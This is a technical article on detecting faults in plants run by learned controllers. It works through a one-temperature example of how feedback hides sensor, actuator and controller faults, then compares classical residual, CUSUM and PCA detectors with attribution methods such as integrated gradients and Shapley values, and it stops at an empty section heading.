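# Detecting faults in learned industrial controllers with attribution and internal monitoring

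## Learned controllers, plant faults and the effect of feedback

Refineries, chemical plants and gas works rely on feedback control. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows. A controller compares these measurements with the values the operator wants (the setpoints) and adjusts actuators such as valves, pumps and compressors to reduce the difference. Traditionally, an engineer writes the controller as a formula and tunes it by hand. Some plants now use a learned controller, which is a trained model, usually a neural network, that reads the measurements and sets the actuators.

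When part of such a plant breaks, the operators have to notice the fault and locate it. One way to help them is attribution, which scores how much each input or internal component of a model contributed to its output. A fault may change what the controller's actions depend on, so a monitor could raise an alarm when the scores shift. How well this can work depends on the fault's measurable effects, which feedback tends to shrink.

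### What a learned controller is

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feedback controller, or policy, as a map from the current measurements, and possibly a setpoint, to the control input. The map is written u = π(y, r), where y is the measurements, r is the setpoint and u is the signal to the actuators. A household thermostat is an example. A controller is learned when the parameters of π come from data.

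In reinforcement learning, engineers define a quantity to minimize, such as energy used plus a penalty for leaving the permitted pressure range. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the policy to reduce this quantity, based on the results of the policy's actions. For industrial equipment, this training happens mostly in a simulator, because the policy has to try bad actions to learn to avoid them.

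Imitation learning starts from a working controller, typically model predictive control. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a controller solves an optimisation problem at every time step, using an internal model to predict how the plant will respond. If this calculation is too slow for the hardware, engineers can run the optimiser offline on many plant states, record the action it chooses in each, and train a network to reproduce those actions. The network only approximates the optimiser, but its computing time is short and constant.

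An engineer who doubts an imitating network's action can rerun the optimiser that the network was trained to imitate and compare the two results. A reinforcement-learning policy has no such expert, so the engineer can only compare it with a stored copy of its weights, which will reveal that the policy has changed but not that it was wrong from the start. Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in guarantee of stability or safety for policies that learn without a model of the plant.

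### Learned controllers in working plants

One of the longer-running examples is a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant run by ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker. The automation company Yokogawa supplied a reinforcement-learning controller, which first ran the column for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted about a year in all. On 30 March 2023, the two companies announced that the plant would formally adopt the controller (Yokogawa, 2023).

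Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, later described the engineering at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Control Global covered his talk in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa. Before the learned controller took over, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. The team trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The team then connected it to the valves. Fixed rules limit what it can do, and the plant's older alarms and interlocks (automatic safety cut-outs) stayed active. Sakura said it had run for more than four years without a problem traceable to the model.

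Other plants have followed. Yokogawa (2025) announced on 29 October 2025 that several coordinated reinforcement-learning agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia. In early results, the process used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gas. The oil company ENEOS (2024) reports that an AI system has run a crude distillation unit at its Kawasaki refinery since January 2024. The unit has 930 sensors, and the system adjusts 13 valves at once. ENEOS does not say what kind of learning the system uses.

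These accounts come from companies that sell or operate the systems, and they cover savings and stability. None describes what the controller did when a sensor drifted or a valve stuck. Most of the evidence on how controllers respond to such faults comes from simulated plants.

### Faults, alarms and delays

The usual vocabulary comes from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), whose *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its acceptable condition. A failure is more serious, because the system has permanently lost the ability to perform its function. A disturbance is an uncontrolled outside input, such as a cold night or a change in the feedstock. Disturbances are not faults, and countering them is a large part of a controller's job.

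A fault can sit in any of four places. The instrumentation text *diagnosing feedback control problems* makes the point with an operator who notices that a variable is not holding at its setpoint. The cause could be any part of the loop:

- the sensor, if its reading carries a bias, drifts or freezes;
- the actuator, if a valve sticks or delivers less than the command asks for;
- the process itself, if a heat exchanger fouls or a pipe leaks;
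- the controller, which for a learned one could mean corrupted weights, the wrong file after an update, or an input that no longer reaches the network.

Detection means deciding that a fault exists, and isolation means deciding where it is. Many classical detectors work from residuals, which are the differences between measured values and the values a model of healthy operation predicts. They raise an alarm when a residual crosses a threshold.

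*Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) defines the false alarm rate as the share of healthy samples that trigger an alarm, and the detection rate as the share of samples after the start of a fault that do. The study sets its thresholds for a false alarm rate of 5%. With a sample every three minutes, as in its simulations, that comes to 24 false alarms per day of healthy operation.

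Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the first alarm, and it means little without the false alarm rate. A detector that used no plant data and raised alarms at random on 5% of samples would "detect" any fault after 20 samples on average, or one hour at one sample every three minutes.

### Two things attribution can explain

Researchers have applied attribution to industrial plants in two quite different ways, and results about one are easy to mistake for results about the other.

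Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a reinforcement-learning controller for industrial air compressors and examined which inputs drove its actions. They tested it in hand-built situations, computed how sharply its action changed with each input, and applied SHAP, a method from game theory that divides an output into additive shares, one per input. System pressure and the demand forecast dominated, while readings from individual compressors mattered less. They explained the controller's own actions to check that the policy made physical sense, and the analysis did not include a fault alarm.

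dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, used SHAP too, but on a separate model that reads plant data and predicts faults. Their data came from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 variables that serves as a standard benchmark. The scores picked out the variables that mattered most to the fault predictions, and as few as 10 of the 52 were enough to match or beat a model that used them all.

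That result is useful for understanding the fault classifier, but it doesn't show how the plant's controller works, and the controller may rely heavily on a variable the classifier ignores. Most published measurements of attribution on plant faults also come from fault classifiers, so their good detection scores are weak evidence that a controller's own attributions would reveal a fault.

### A plant small enough to solve by hand

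A plant with a single temperature is enough to show what faults do under feedback. Let x be the deviation of the temperature from its setpoint, so that x = 0 is perfect control. From one time step to the next,

x(next) = 0.9x + 0.5u + 0.2d + noise

Here u is the command to the actuator and d is a disturbance, say an unusually warm feed. IFAC's definition treats a disturbance as unknown, but in this plant an instrument measures d, so the controller can act on it before the temperature moves. Two sensors, y1 and y2, both measure x. The controller is

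u = −(0.6y1 + 0.2y2 + 0.4d)

A real learned controller would be a nonlinear network with many more inputs. The linear formula stands in for such a network near one steady operating point. Its three weights represent the result of training, including the disproportionate reliance on y1.

When everything works, y1 and y2 both equal x, and the command is u = −0.8x − 0.4d. Substituting this into the plant equation gives x(next) = 0.9x − 0.4x − 0.2d + 0.2d = 0.5x. The disturbance cancels exactly, and any deviation halves at every step. With d = 2, the healthy temperature still settles at 0, with the command at −0.8.

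To find where the plant settles under a fault, drop the noise, set x(next) equal to x and solve.

In fault A, sensor y1 reads 2 too high and d = 0. The command becomes −(0.8x + 1.2), so the temperature settles where x = 0.5x − 0.6, which is x = −1.2. The faulty sensor then reads −1.2 + 2 = 0.8, the good one reads −1.2, and the command is −(0.48 − 0.24) = −0.24.

In Fault B, the actuator works at half strength, with d = 2. The plant receives 0.25u instead of 0.5u, while the controller still computes u = −(0.8x + 0.8). At steady state, x = 0.7x + 0.2, so x settles at 0.67 and the command u at −1.33.

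In fault C, the controller has lost its weight on d, again with d = 2. The command becomes −0.8x, so at steady state x = 0.5x + 0.4. The temperature settles at 0.8 and the command at −0.64.

| Case | d | True x | y1 | y2 | Command u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| A: y1 biased by +2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.24 |
| B: actuator at half strength | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
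| C: controller without its weight on d | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.64 |

Faults B and C lead to almost the same temperature, so with any realistic noise an operator watching only the thermometers would struggle to tell them apart. However, the controller's commands differ by a factor of two. The command is larger in magnitude than the healthy −0.8 under fault B and smaller under fault C.

Detecting either fault also depends on the disturbance. When d = 0, the temperature settles at 0 with either fault. Fault C then has no effect on the plant data, because the missing weight would have multiplied a zero.

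### How feedback hides a fault

When the bias in Fault A appears, y1 jumps to 2 while the true temperature x is still 0. The controller responds to the false reading by cooling the plant. Over the next three steps, x falls to −0.6, −0.9 and −1.05, and y1 drops to 1.4, 1.1 and 0.95 before settling at 0.8. For a bias of any size b, x settles at −0.6b and y1 at 0.4b, so 60% of the sensor's error becomes a real change in temperature and 40% remains visible in the reading.

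Ignoring noise, an alarm that fires when y1 exceeds 1 would sound for three samples and then stop while the temperature was still moving away from its setpoint. If the same bias developed slowly over several days, the alarm would never sound, because y1 would never rise much above 0.8. Checking each sensor against its own limit would be worse, because the healthy sensor, at −1.2, looks further from normal than the broken one.

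The difference between the two sensors stays at 2 throughout, because both respond equally to any change the controller makes to x. However, this difference doesn't show which sensor is wrong, and it can't be measured in a plant with only one sensor per variable.

Many industrial controllers can hide a sensor fault more thoroughly than this one does because they include integral action, which keeps adjusting the command until no measured error remains. If this plant had integral action on y1 alone, y1 would return to 0 and the display would show perfect control, while the true temperature would settle at −2. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes the same effect in a device that uses electric current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. If the control design does not account for a fault in the current sensor, the measured current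 converges to the setpoint but the true current does not.

Feedback protects the plant from faults B and C but also hides them. Under fault B, the temperature would have drifted up to 2 if the command had stayed at its healthy value of −0.8, but feedback holds it at 0.67. Under fault C, the temperature would have reached 4 instead of 0.8 without any response to temperature. This is better for the product, but it leaves a detector that watches the temperature with only a third of the signal under fault B and a fifth under fault C. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) states the general rule that feedback attenuates the effect of a fault, which makes faults harder to detect in a closed loop.

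Feedback can hide most signs of a fault, even in a plant of realistic size. In Fault 5 of the Tennessee Eastman simulation, the cooling water entering the condenser changes temperature abruptly. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that about 32 of the 52 variables start to oscillate, and that all 41 sensor measurements return to their earlier values after about ten hours. Only the flow of cooling water, which the control system has changed to compensate, stays abnormal. A common statistical detector, which compressed the 52 variables into 12 combinations, raised an alarm on only 33% of the samples after the fault. The ten hours of oscillation make up a quarter of those samples, so the detector probably detected the oscillation and missed most of what followed. The paper's own neural network, which predicts every variable separately, raised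 an alarm on every sample after the fault.

Researchers differ on whether a monitor should raise an alarm when the controller is already compensating for a fault. In Fault 3 of the same simulation, the temperature of one feed stream changes and the control system compensates immediately. The neural network raised an alarm on 5% of samples, about its false alarm rate, and the paper counts this as a success because the operator has nothing to do. Vachtsevanos warns in *Diagnosis of Fault Modes Masked by Control Loops* that loops that compensate for ordinary disturbances can also mask severe faults, so that early damage goes unnoticed while the plant burns extra fuel.

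The disagreement is partly about terminology. A warmer feed is a disturbance in IFAC's sense, although the benchmark lists it as a fault, and a monitor can reasonably raise no alarm for it. A valve that is slowly losing effectiveness is a fault, but the temperatures look much the same in both cases as long as the controller can compensate. A monitor tuned to ignore whatever the controller compensates for would also miss the failing valve until it was fully open and the controller could no longer compensate.

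## Building the classical fault detector first

For decades, engineers have detected plant faults from the measurements and commands that a plant already records, without looking inside the controller. A monitor based on attribution is worth adding only if it finds faults that these classical methods miss, finds them sooner or locates them more precisely.

Each added monitor also brings its own false alarms. Chiang and Braatz (2002), in *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, ran two detectors on the same simulated plant. One raised an alarm on 2.6% of healthy samples and the other on 2.0%. An operator who responded to both would have had false alarms on 4.6% of healthy samples.

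### Comparing the plant with a model

When two sensors measure the same quantity, their readings should differ only by noise. A parity check tests this by subtracting one reading from the other. In the one-temperature plant from the previous section, the parity residual is y1 − y2, which stays at 2.0 under the sensor bias of fault A. Under faults B and C it is zero, because both sensors still read correctly.

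A parity check can also compare one sensor with its own past. The plant equation predicts the next temperature from the current one, the command and the disturbance, so the residual

r = y2(next) − (0.9y2 + 0.5u + 0.2d)

is zero apart from noise while the plant is healthy. Under fault B, where the actuator works at half strength, the command settles at −1.33. The model expects this command to change the temperature by −0.67, but the actual change is −0.33, which leaves a residual of 0.33.

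Under fault C, where the controller has lost its weight on the disturbance, the residual is zero because the plant is healthy and responds to the poor command exactly as the plant model predicts. Catching this fault with a model requires a model of the controller, such as a stored copy running on the same measurements. The copy would command −1.44, while the plant received −0.64.

An observer extends the one-step prediction. It keeps a running estimate x̂ of the temperature and corrects it at every step by a fraction L of the latest error:

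x̂(next) = 0.9x̂ + 0.5u + 0.2d + L(y2 − x̂)

The residual is now y2 − x̂. With L = 0.9, the old estimate cancels out and the observer reduces to the one-step prediction. With L = 0.4, the unexplained 0.33 under fault B builds up over several steps until the residual settles at 0.67. If the noise comes mainly from the process, the noise in the residual grows by only about 15%, so the fault stands out more clearly. However, the response is slower, and small model errors build up in the same way as the fault. *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals* (2026) gives a general form for every observer-based residual, which is the difference between the filtered measurements and the filtered commands, filtered again if useful.

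In parameter estimation, the engineer refits a number in the model and checks whether it has moved. Solving the plant equation for the strength of the actuator gives

gain = (x(next) − 0.9x − 0.2d) / u

Under fault B this is (0.67 − 0.60 − 0.40) / (−1.33) = 0.25, half the healthy value of 0.5. This estimate points to the actuator and shows how much strength it has lost, which a residual of 0.33 does not. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) similarly keeps the model's predictions from past measurements fixed and estimates only the changes in each actuator's effect. The example needs the same restriction because u always equals −0.8x − 0.4d while the controller works, so plant records alone cannot separate the effect of the command from the effects of temperature and disturbance. When x and d are both near zero, so is u, and the estimate is mostly noise.

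| Case | Parity residual | Prediction residual | Estimated actuator gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, d = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A: y1 biased by +2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: actuator at half strength | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| C: controller without its weight on d | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The predictions in the table start from the healthy sensor y2. If they started from y1, fault A would produce a residual of 2.0 for one sample and 0.2 after that, because each new prediction would start from a reading with the same bias.

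All of this assumes the model is right and an instrument measures the disturbance. Without that instrument, a disturbance of 2 would leave a residual of 0.4 in a healthy plant, more than fault B produces. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) uses the standard remedy, disturbance decoupling, where the designer looks for a combination of signals that cancels the disturbance but keeps the fault. The parity residual does this for sensor faults, since any change in the true temperature cancels out. No such combination exists for fault B, because the disturbance and the actuator affect the temperature through the same equation.

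### Choosing a threshold, and adding up small deviations

The usual threshold is a multiple m of the residual's standard deviation in healthy operation. If the noise is Gaussian and m = 3, a healthy residual stays within the threshold 99.7% of the time. At one sample every three minutes, each residual then causes a little over one false alarm a day, compared with about 22 for m = 2. *Distributed Algorithms for Filtering, Estimation, and Fault Detection over Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2026) describes the choice of m as a direct trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. The chance of catching a fault also depends on the fault's size, which the engineer rarely knows in advance.

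Small faults are hard to detect with any test that considers one sample at a time. Suppose each temperature sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives y1 − y2 a standard deviation of about 0.14, and y1 develops a bias of 0.2. Feedback reduces the visible shift in y1 to 0.08. The parity residual still shifts by the full 0.2, but its three-standard-deviation threshold is 0.42. Only about 6% of samples would cross it, and the first alarm would take 17 samples on average.

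The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up deviations over time. With z as the residual divided by its standard deviation, it is

S(next) = max(0, S + z − k)

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. The slack k is subtracted at every step, so healthy noise keeps pulling the sum back to zero. A second sum with the sign of z reversed covers deviations in the other direction. Bin Shams, Budman and Duever (2010), in *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques*, give the usual rule for the slack, which is half the shift that the engineer wants to detect.

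Here the shift is 0.2 / 0.14 = 1.43 standard deviations, so k = 0.7. The sum grows by about 0.73 per step and crosses h = 5 after about 7 steps, which is faster than the three-standard-deviation threshold detects this fault. By a standard approximation, the two sums together would raise a false alarm roughly once in 2,900 healthy samples, compared with once in 370 for the three-standard-deviation threshold.

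That advantage depends on the noise being independent from one sample to the next and on the healthy residual averaging exactly zero. If the two sensors had a constant calibration offset of 0.1, it would cancel the slack, and the CUSUM would probably raise an alarm within a few dozen healthy samples. The offset would hardly affect the simple threshold.

### Learning healthy operation from data

A large plant may have no reliable model, but it usually has years of records. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses these records to find how the variables normally move together. The engineer takes data from a healthy reference period, scales each variable to mean zero and variance one, and computes the covariance matrix. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a direction in the data, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along that direction. The few directions with the largest variances, collected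 in a matrix P, describe most of the variation in normal operation.

For a new sample x, the scores t = Pᵀx locate it along those directions. Two statistics then summarize how unusual it is:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₗ²/λₗ

SPE = ‖x − PPᵀx‖²

T² is large when the plant moves unusually far along a familiar pattern. The squared prediction error (SPE, called Q in many papers) is large when the variables stop fitting the familiar patterns.

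In healthy data the two temperature sensors rise and fall together, so PCA keeps their average as the main direction and leaves their difference as the residual. Ignoring the scaling, which is the same for both sensors, SPE equals (y1 − y2)²/2, so fitting PCA to the data recovers the parity check. Under fault A the readings are 0.8 and −1.2, and SPE is 2. Their average is only −0.2, so T² barely changes, even though the true temperature is 1.2 below its setpoint.

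*OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents run a chemical process, shows a similar pattern in a simulated pressure sensor fault. SPE rose first because the biased reading no longer fitted the other measurements. The larger rise in T² came at about 47 minutes, roughly half an hour after the fault began, once the false reading had affected how the plant was running.

If the data include the command and the disturbance, PCA also models the controller, because healthy samples satisfy u = −0.8x − 0.4d. Fault C breaks this relation by 0.8, so SPE can detect it without a stored copy of the controller. If the learned controller were nonlinear, PCA could capture the relation only approximately, near one operating point. Fault B breaks neither relation, because the sensors agree and the controller computes its command correctly. SPE therefore misses it, and T² rises only if the new temperature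 and command are unusual for this plant.

Dynamic PCA addresses this by including several consecutive samples in each data point. A healthy deviation halves at every step, but under fault B the temperature stays at 0.67. This leaves 0.33 unexplained, the same amount as in the model-based prediction.

With plenty of reference data, the T² threshold comes from a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are directions in P. For SPE, *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) uses the threshold g·χ²(h), with g = θ₂/θ₁ and h = θ₁²/θ₂ degrees of freedom. θ₁ is the sum of the variances along the directions that PCA discarded, and θ₂ is the sum of the squares of those variances. These formulas assume Gaussian data with a constant mean, and the usual false alarm calculations also assume independent samples. Plant data often violate all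 three assumptions. For example, tanks and reactors respond slowly, so each sample resembles the last.

In *Fault detection in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark process*, Rato and Reis (2013) warn that theoretical thresholds can give very different false alarm rates for different methods. They adjusted every threshold by trial and error until it produced 1% false alarms on a second fault-free data set. Any comparison between a classical detector and an attribution monitor needs the same step, or the one with the looser threshold will look better.

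### Contribution plots and smearing

After an SPE alarm, the operator needs to know which variable caused it. SPE is a sum of squares with one term per variable, so the simplest approach is to plot the terms. This contribution plot is the classical form of attribution, and it explains the detector's alarm rather than the controller's action.

Contribution plots can make healthy variables look faulty. Under fault A, the PCA residuals are 1 for y1 and −1 for y2, so each sensor contributes 1 to the SPE of 2, even though one of them is healthy. This effect, called smearing, occurs because PCA reconstructs each variable from all the variables it normally moves with, so an error in one spreads to the others.

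A healthy variable can even account for most of SPE, as Alcala and Qin show with three variables that obey a single linear relation. If the squared weights in that relation are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.11 and only the third variable is faulty, the third variable contributes 11% of SPE, while the healthy first variable contributes 64%. These shares are the same for a fault of any size, so waiting for the fault to grow does not help identify the faulty variable.

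Their remedy is the reconstruction-based contribution. For each variable in turn, the method finds the corrected reading that would make SPE as small as possible, and scores the variable by how far SPE falls. The formula is

RBCᵢ = eᵢ² / cᵢᵢ

where eᵢ is the unexplained part of variable i, and cᵢᵢ is the fraction of a change in variable i that remains in its own unexplained part. Alcala and Qin prove that if one sensor is faulty and the fault is large enough to swamp normal variation, no healthy variable scores higher than the faulty one.

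The proof allows ties. In the three-variable example, all three scores are equal. Under fault A, both temperature sensors score 2, because correcting either one would make them agree again. Breaking the tie between the sensors requires another relation, such as the plant equation, which y2 satisfies and y1 does not.

In a simulation with six variables and 2,000 random single-sensor faults, Alcala and Qin found that SPE detected 78% of the faults. For the detected faults, ordinary SPE contributions identified the right sensor 78% of the time, and reconstruction-based contributions did so 91% of the time.

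The improvement does not extend to simultaneous faults. Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, simulated faults in two sensors at once and found that ordinary SPE contributions identified both correctly in at most 7% of cases. Picking the sensors whose scaled readings were furthest from normal worked better than any contribution method. They advise using contributions only when the principal components have a sound physical meaning.

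However, their simulation had no controller. They added each fault to a recorded sample, so the healthy variables did not react to it. When a controller responds to the fault, picking the most abnormal reading can identify the wrong sensor, as it would in fault A.

Collecting evidence over time can reduce smearing. In *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022), Cartocci, Costante and colleagues added artificial biases to the airspeed readings in flight data from a light aircraft with 18 monitored sensors. At each sample, the sensor with the largest contribution gained 0.01 points and every other sensor lost 0.005. The method identified a sensor as faulty only once its score reached 0.2, which takes at least 20 samples, or two seconds of flight. This filter reduced misidentifications, especially for small faults. They assumed that another system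 had already detected the fault with no delay, so their results cover only fault isolation.

### Detection rates in the Tennessee Eastman plant

Most published comparisons of these methods use the Tennessee Eastman Process, the simulated plant from the previous section. Eastman Chemical based it on a real process, with the chemistry altered to protect trade secrets. Four gases react to form two liquid products, which pass through a condenser, a separator and a stripper, while a compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor. The simulator has 41 measurements and 12 adjustable inputs. Researchers usually drop the stirrer speed, which never changes, and monitor the other 52 variables.

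In the standard test data, each run lasts 48 hours with a sample every three minutes, and the fault starts after eight hours. The 21 faults include sudden changes in feed or cooling water, random variation, a slow drift in the reaction, and sticking valves. Conventional feedback loops control the plant. A learned controller would move the valves differently, so the detection rates could change.

Rato and Reis tested all 21 faults at a false alarm rate of 1%. For a selection of these faults, the table gives the percentage of samples after the fault began that raised an alarm. The last column gives the results for their own method, a form of dynamic PCA that predicts each new sample from earlier ones and applies a T² test to the prediction error.

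| Fault | T² | SPE | Prediction-error T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feed composition, sudden change | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| 4: reactor cooling water temperature, sudden change | 21.8 | 98.0 | 99.8 |
| 5: condenser cooling water temperature, sudden change | 25.7 | 21.7 | 99.9 |
| 10: feed C temperature, random variation | 36.7 | 15.4 | 95.6 |
| 14: reactor cooling valve sticks | 98.8 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
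| 3: feed D temperature, sudden change | 3.6 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 9: feed D temperature, random variation | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 15: condenser cooling valve sticks | 3.5 | 0.7 | 38.5 |

Averaged over all 21 faults, T² raised an alarm on 57% of faulty samples, SPE on 60% and the prediction-error test on 84%. A classical method that accounts for time can therefore detect much of what ordinary PCA misses, so an attribution monitor that outperforms only ordinary PCA may add nothing to classical methods.

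Ordinary PCA flags samples from faults 3, 9 and 15 about as often as it flags normal samples, so its alarms carry almost no information about these faults. More flexible models of single samples do little better. *Second-Order Component Analysis for Fault Detection* (2021) reports that on fault 15, PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA and a neural network trained to reproduce its input each missed 94% to 97% of samples. Chiang and Braatz combined statistics over a moving window with a map of cause and effect in the plant, and detected 13%, 11% and 25% of samples for faults 3, 9 and 15, at their higher false alarm rate of 4.6%. The neural network in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) improves on earlier networks for several hard faults, including 9 and 15.

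Many studies leave out the three faults, which makes their averages look better. Without these faults, the averages from Rato and Reis rise to 65% for T² and 70% for SPE. *Explainability* (2021), which also excludes them, reports similar averages, 62% and 75%.

Missing faults 3 and 9 may not matter much, since both are feed disturbances that the control system compensates for. Fault 15 is a sticking condenser valve that someone should repair. The reactor valve in fault 14 also sticks, and every method in the table detects it almost immediately, so the difficulty with fault 15 is that the condenser valve disturbs the rest of the plant so little.

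Bin Shams and colleagues detected faults 3, 9 and 15 with CUSUMs by choosing one variable for each fault. For fault 3 they watched the command to the reactor's cooling water, because the control system holds the reactor temperature steady by changing that flow. The first alarm came after 127 hours on average. For the other two they used a version of the CUSUM that responds to changes in variability, and detection took 8 hours for fault 9 and 41 hours for fault 15. A CUSUM over all the measurements had failed to detect any of the three, so the result depended on knowing which variable each fault would affect. When they combined the three CUSUMs into a single T² chart, detection took 276 hours for fault 9 and 90 hours for fault 15.

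For faults 3 and 15, the useful variable was a command from the control system. An attribution monitor also works from the controller's commands, so the sticking condenser valve is a fair test for it. To improve on the classical result, the monitor would have to raise an alarm in less than 41 hours at the same false alarm rate, without anyone specifying which valve to check.

The controller itself affects that delay. Bin Shams and colleagues retuned the loop around the condenser valve and detected fault 15 considerably sooner, but the valve command then varied more, which can wear out the valve.

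## Attributing a control action to the controller's inputs

The classical detectors compare the controller's command with other signals. Attribution splits that command into parts, one for each input the controller reads. When a valve command changes, an engineer can then check whether a temperature, a flow or a demand forecast caused the change.

The example controller, u = −(0.6y1 + 0.2y2 + 0.4d), has inputs z = (y1, y2, d), and its weights show how much each input matters. A neural network has no formula that can be read this way, but the methods below work on both kinds of controller.

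### Three ways to score an input

Gradient sensitivity is the slope of the command with respect to one input:

gᵢ = ∂u/∂zᵢ

The example controller's slopes are −0.6, −0.2 and −0.4 in every state of the plant, but a network's slopes change with the operating point. They predict the effect of a small change in each input, and an input that the network ignores has a slope of zero. However, the slopes don't add up to the command, and each one depends on the units of its input, so the engineer must scale the inputs before comparing a temperature's slope with a flow's.

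Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compares the current inputs with a reference input z′. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from z′ to z and averages the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (zᵢ − z′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂u/∂zᵢ(z′ + α(z − z′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the current input. The scores always add up to u(z) − u(z′), a property called completeness. Two networks that compute the same commands get the same scores, whatever their weights. The 2017 paper argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with a certain set of properties, but others found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. It also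 shows that the method works for functions with sharp corners, such as a command with a hard limit.

A Shapley calculation switches the inputs one at a time from their reference values to their current values, records how far the command moves at each switch, and averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and n is the number of inputs. v(S) is the command when the inputs in S have their current values and the rest have their reference values. The factor in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before input i. Shapley values also add up to u(z) − u(z′). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, restate Shapley's 1953 proof that no other rule produces scores with this sum while also giving interchangeable inputs equal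 scores, giving irrelevant inputs zero, and giving the sum of two functions the sum of their scores. SHAP is a family of methods that approximate these values, usually by averaging over many reference inputs.

For a linear controller, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree. Each score is the input's weight times its distance from the reference input.

### A command at its limit

The two methods can disagree once an actuator reaches its limit. Suppose the command cannot go below −1, so that

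u = max(−1, −(0.6y1 + 0.2y2 + 0.4d))

With x = 1 and d = 2, both sensors read 1. The formula gives −1.6, and the plant receives −1.

The gradient is zero for every input because a small change in any of them leaves the command at −1. Sundararajan and colleagues use a similar example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part, the gradient is zero even though the input produced the whole output. A plot of the controller's gradients would suggest that none of the sensor readings affected the command, when together they had driven it to maximum cooling.

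With a reference input of zero, the unlimited command goes from 0 to −1.6 along the integrated gradients path. The command hits the limit at α = 0.625, and its gradient with respect to each input is zero after that. Each input therefore keeps 62.5% of the score it would have had without the limit, which gives −0.375 for y1, −0.125 for y2 and −0.5 for d.

For the Shapley values there are six orders to average:

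| Order of switching | y1 | y2 | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1, y2, d | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| y1, d, y2 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| y2, y1, d | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| y2, d, y1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| d, y1, y2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| d, y2, y1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.333 | −0.133 | −0.533 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.375 | −0.125 | −0.5 |

Both sets of scores add up to −1. They differ because integrated gradients changes the inputs together, so the limit reduces all the scores in the same proportion. Shapley values change the inputs one at a time, and the command may already be at its limit when a later input changes. This reduces y1's score the most, to 56% of its value without the limit, compared with 67% for y2 and d.

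Attribution methods can disagree widely about the same output. Sundararajan and colleagues show that for min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a reference input of zero, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values attribute half to each input. They consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

For a saturated actuator, integrated gradients is the better default. In this example it preserves the 3:1:4 ratio between the inputs' contributions before the limit is applied, and it needs far fewer calculations when there are many inputs. But neither method shows how far past the limit the controller has gone. If d rose to 5, the formula would give −2.8 before the limit, but the scores would still add up to −1.

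The engineer should therefore also attribute the command before the limit is applied, if the software exposes it. In this example, doing so gives −0.6, −0.2 and −0.8, and the gradients are normal again. These scores describe the command the controller computed, while those calculated after the limit describe the command the plant received.

Some networks limit the command with an S-shaped function in the last layer. Their slopes shrink gradually as the command nears its limit, so the value to attribute is the one just before that function. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023) studied a flight controller of this kind, with the function scaled to the limits of the aircraft's control surfaces. Using SHAP, they found that the controller had learned nearly linear control laws with a changing slope,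 even in strongly nonlinear flight.

### Computing the scores between samples

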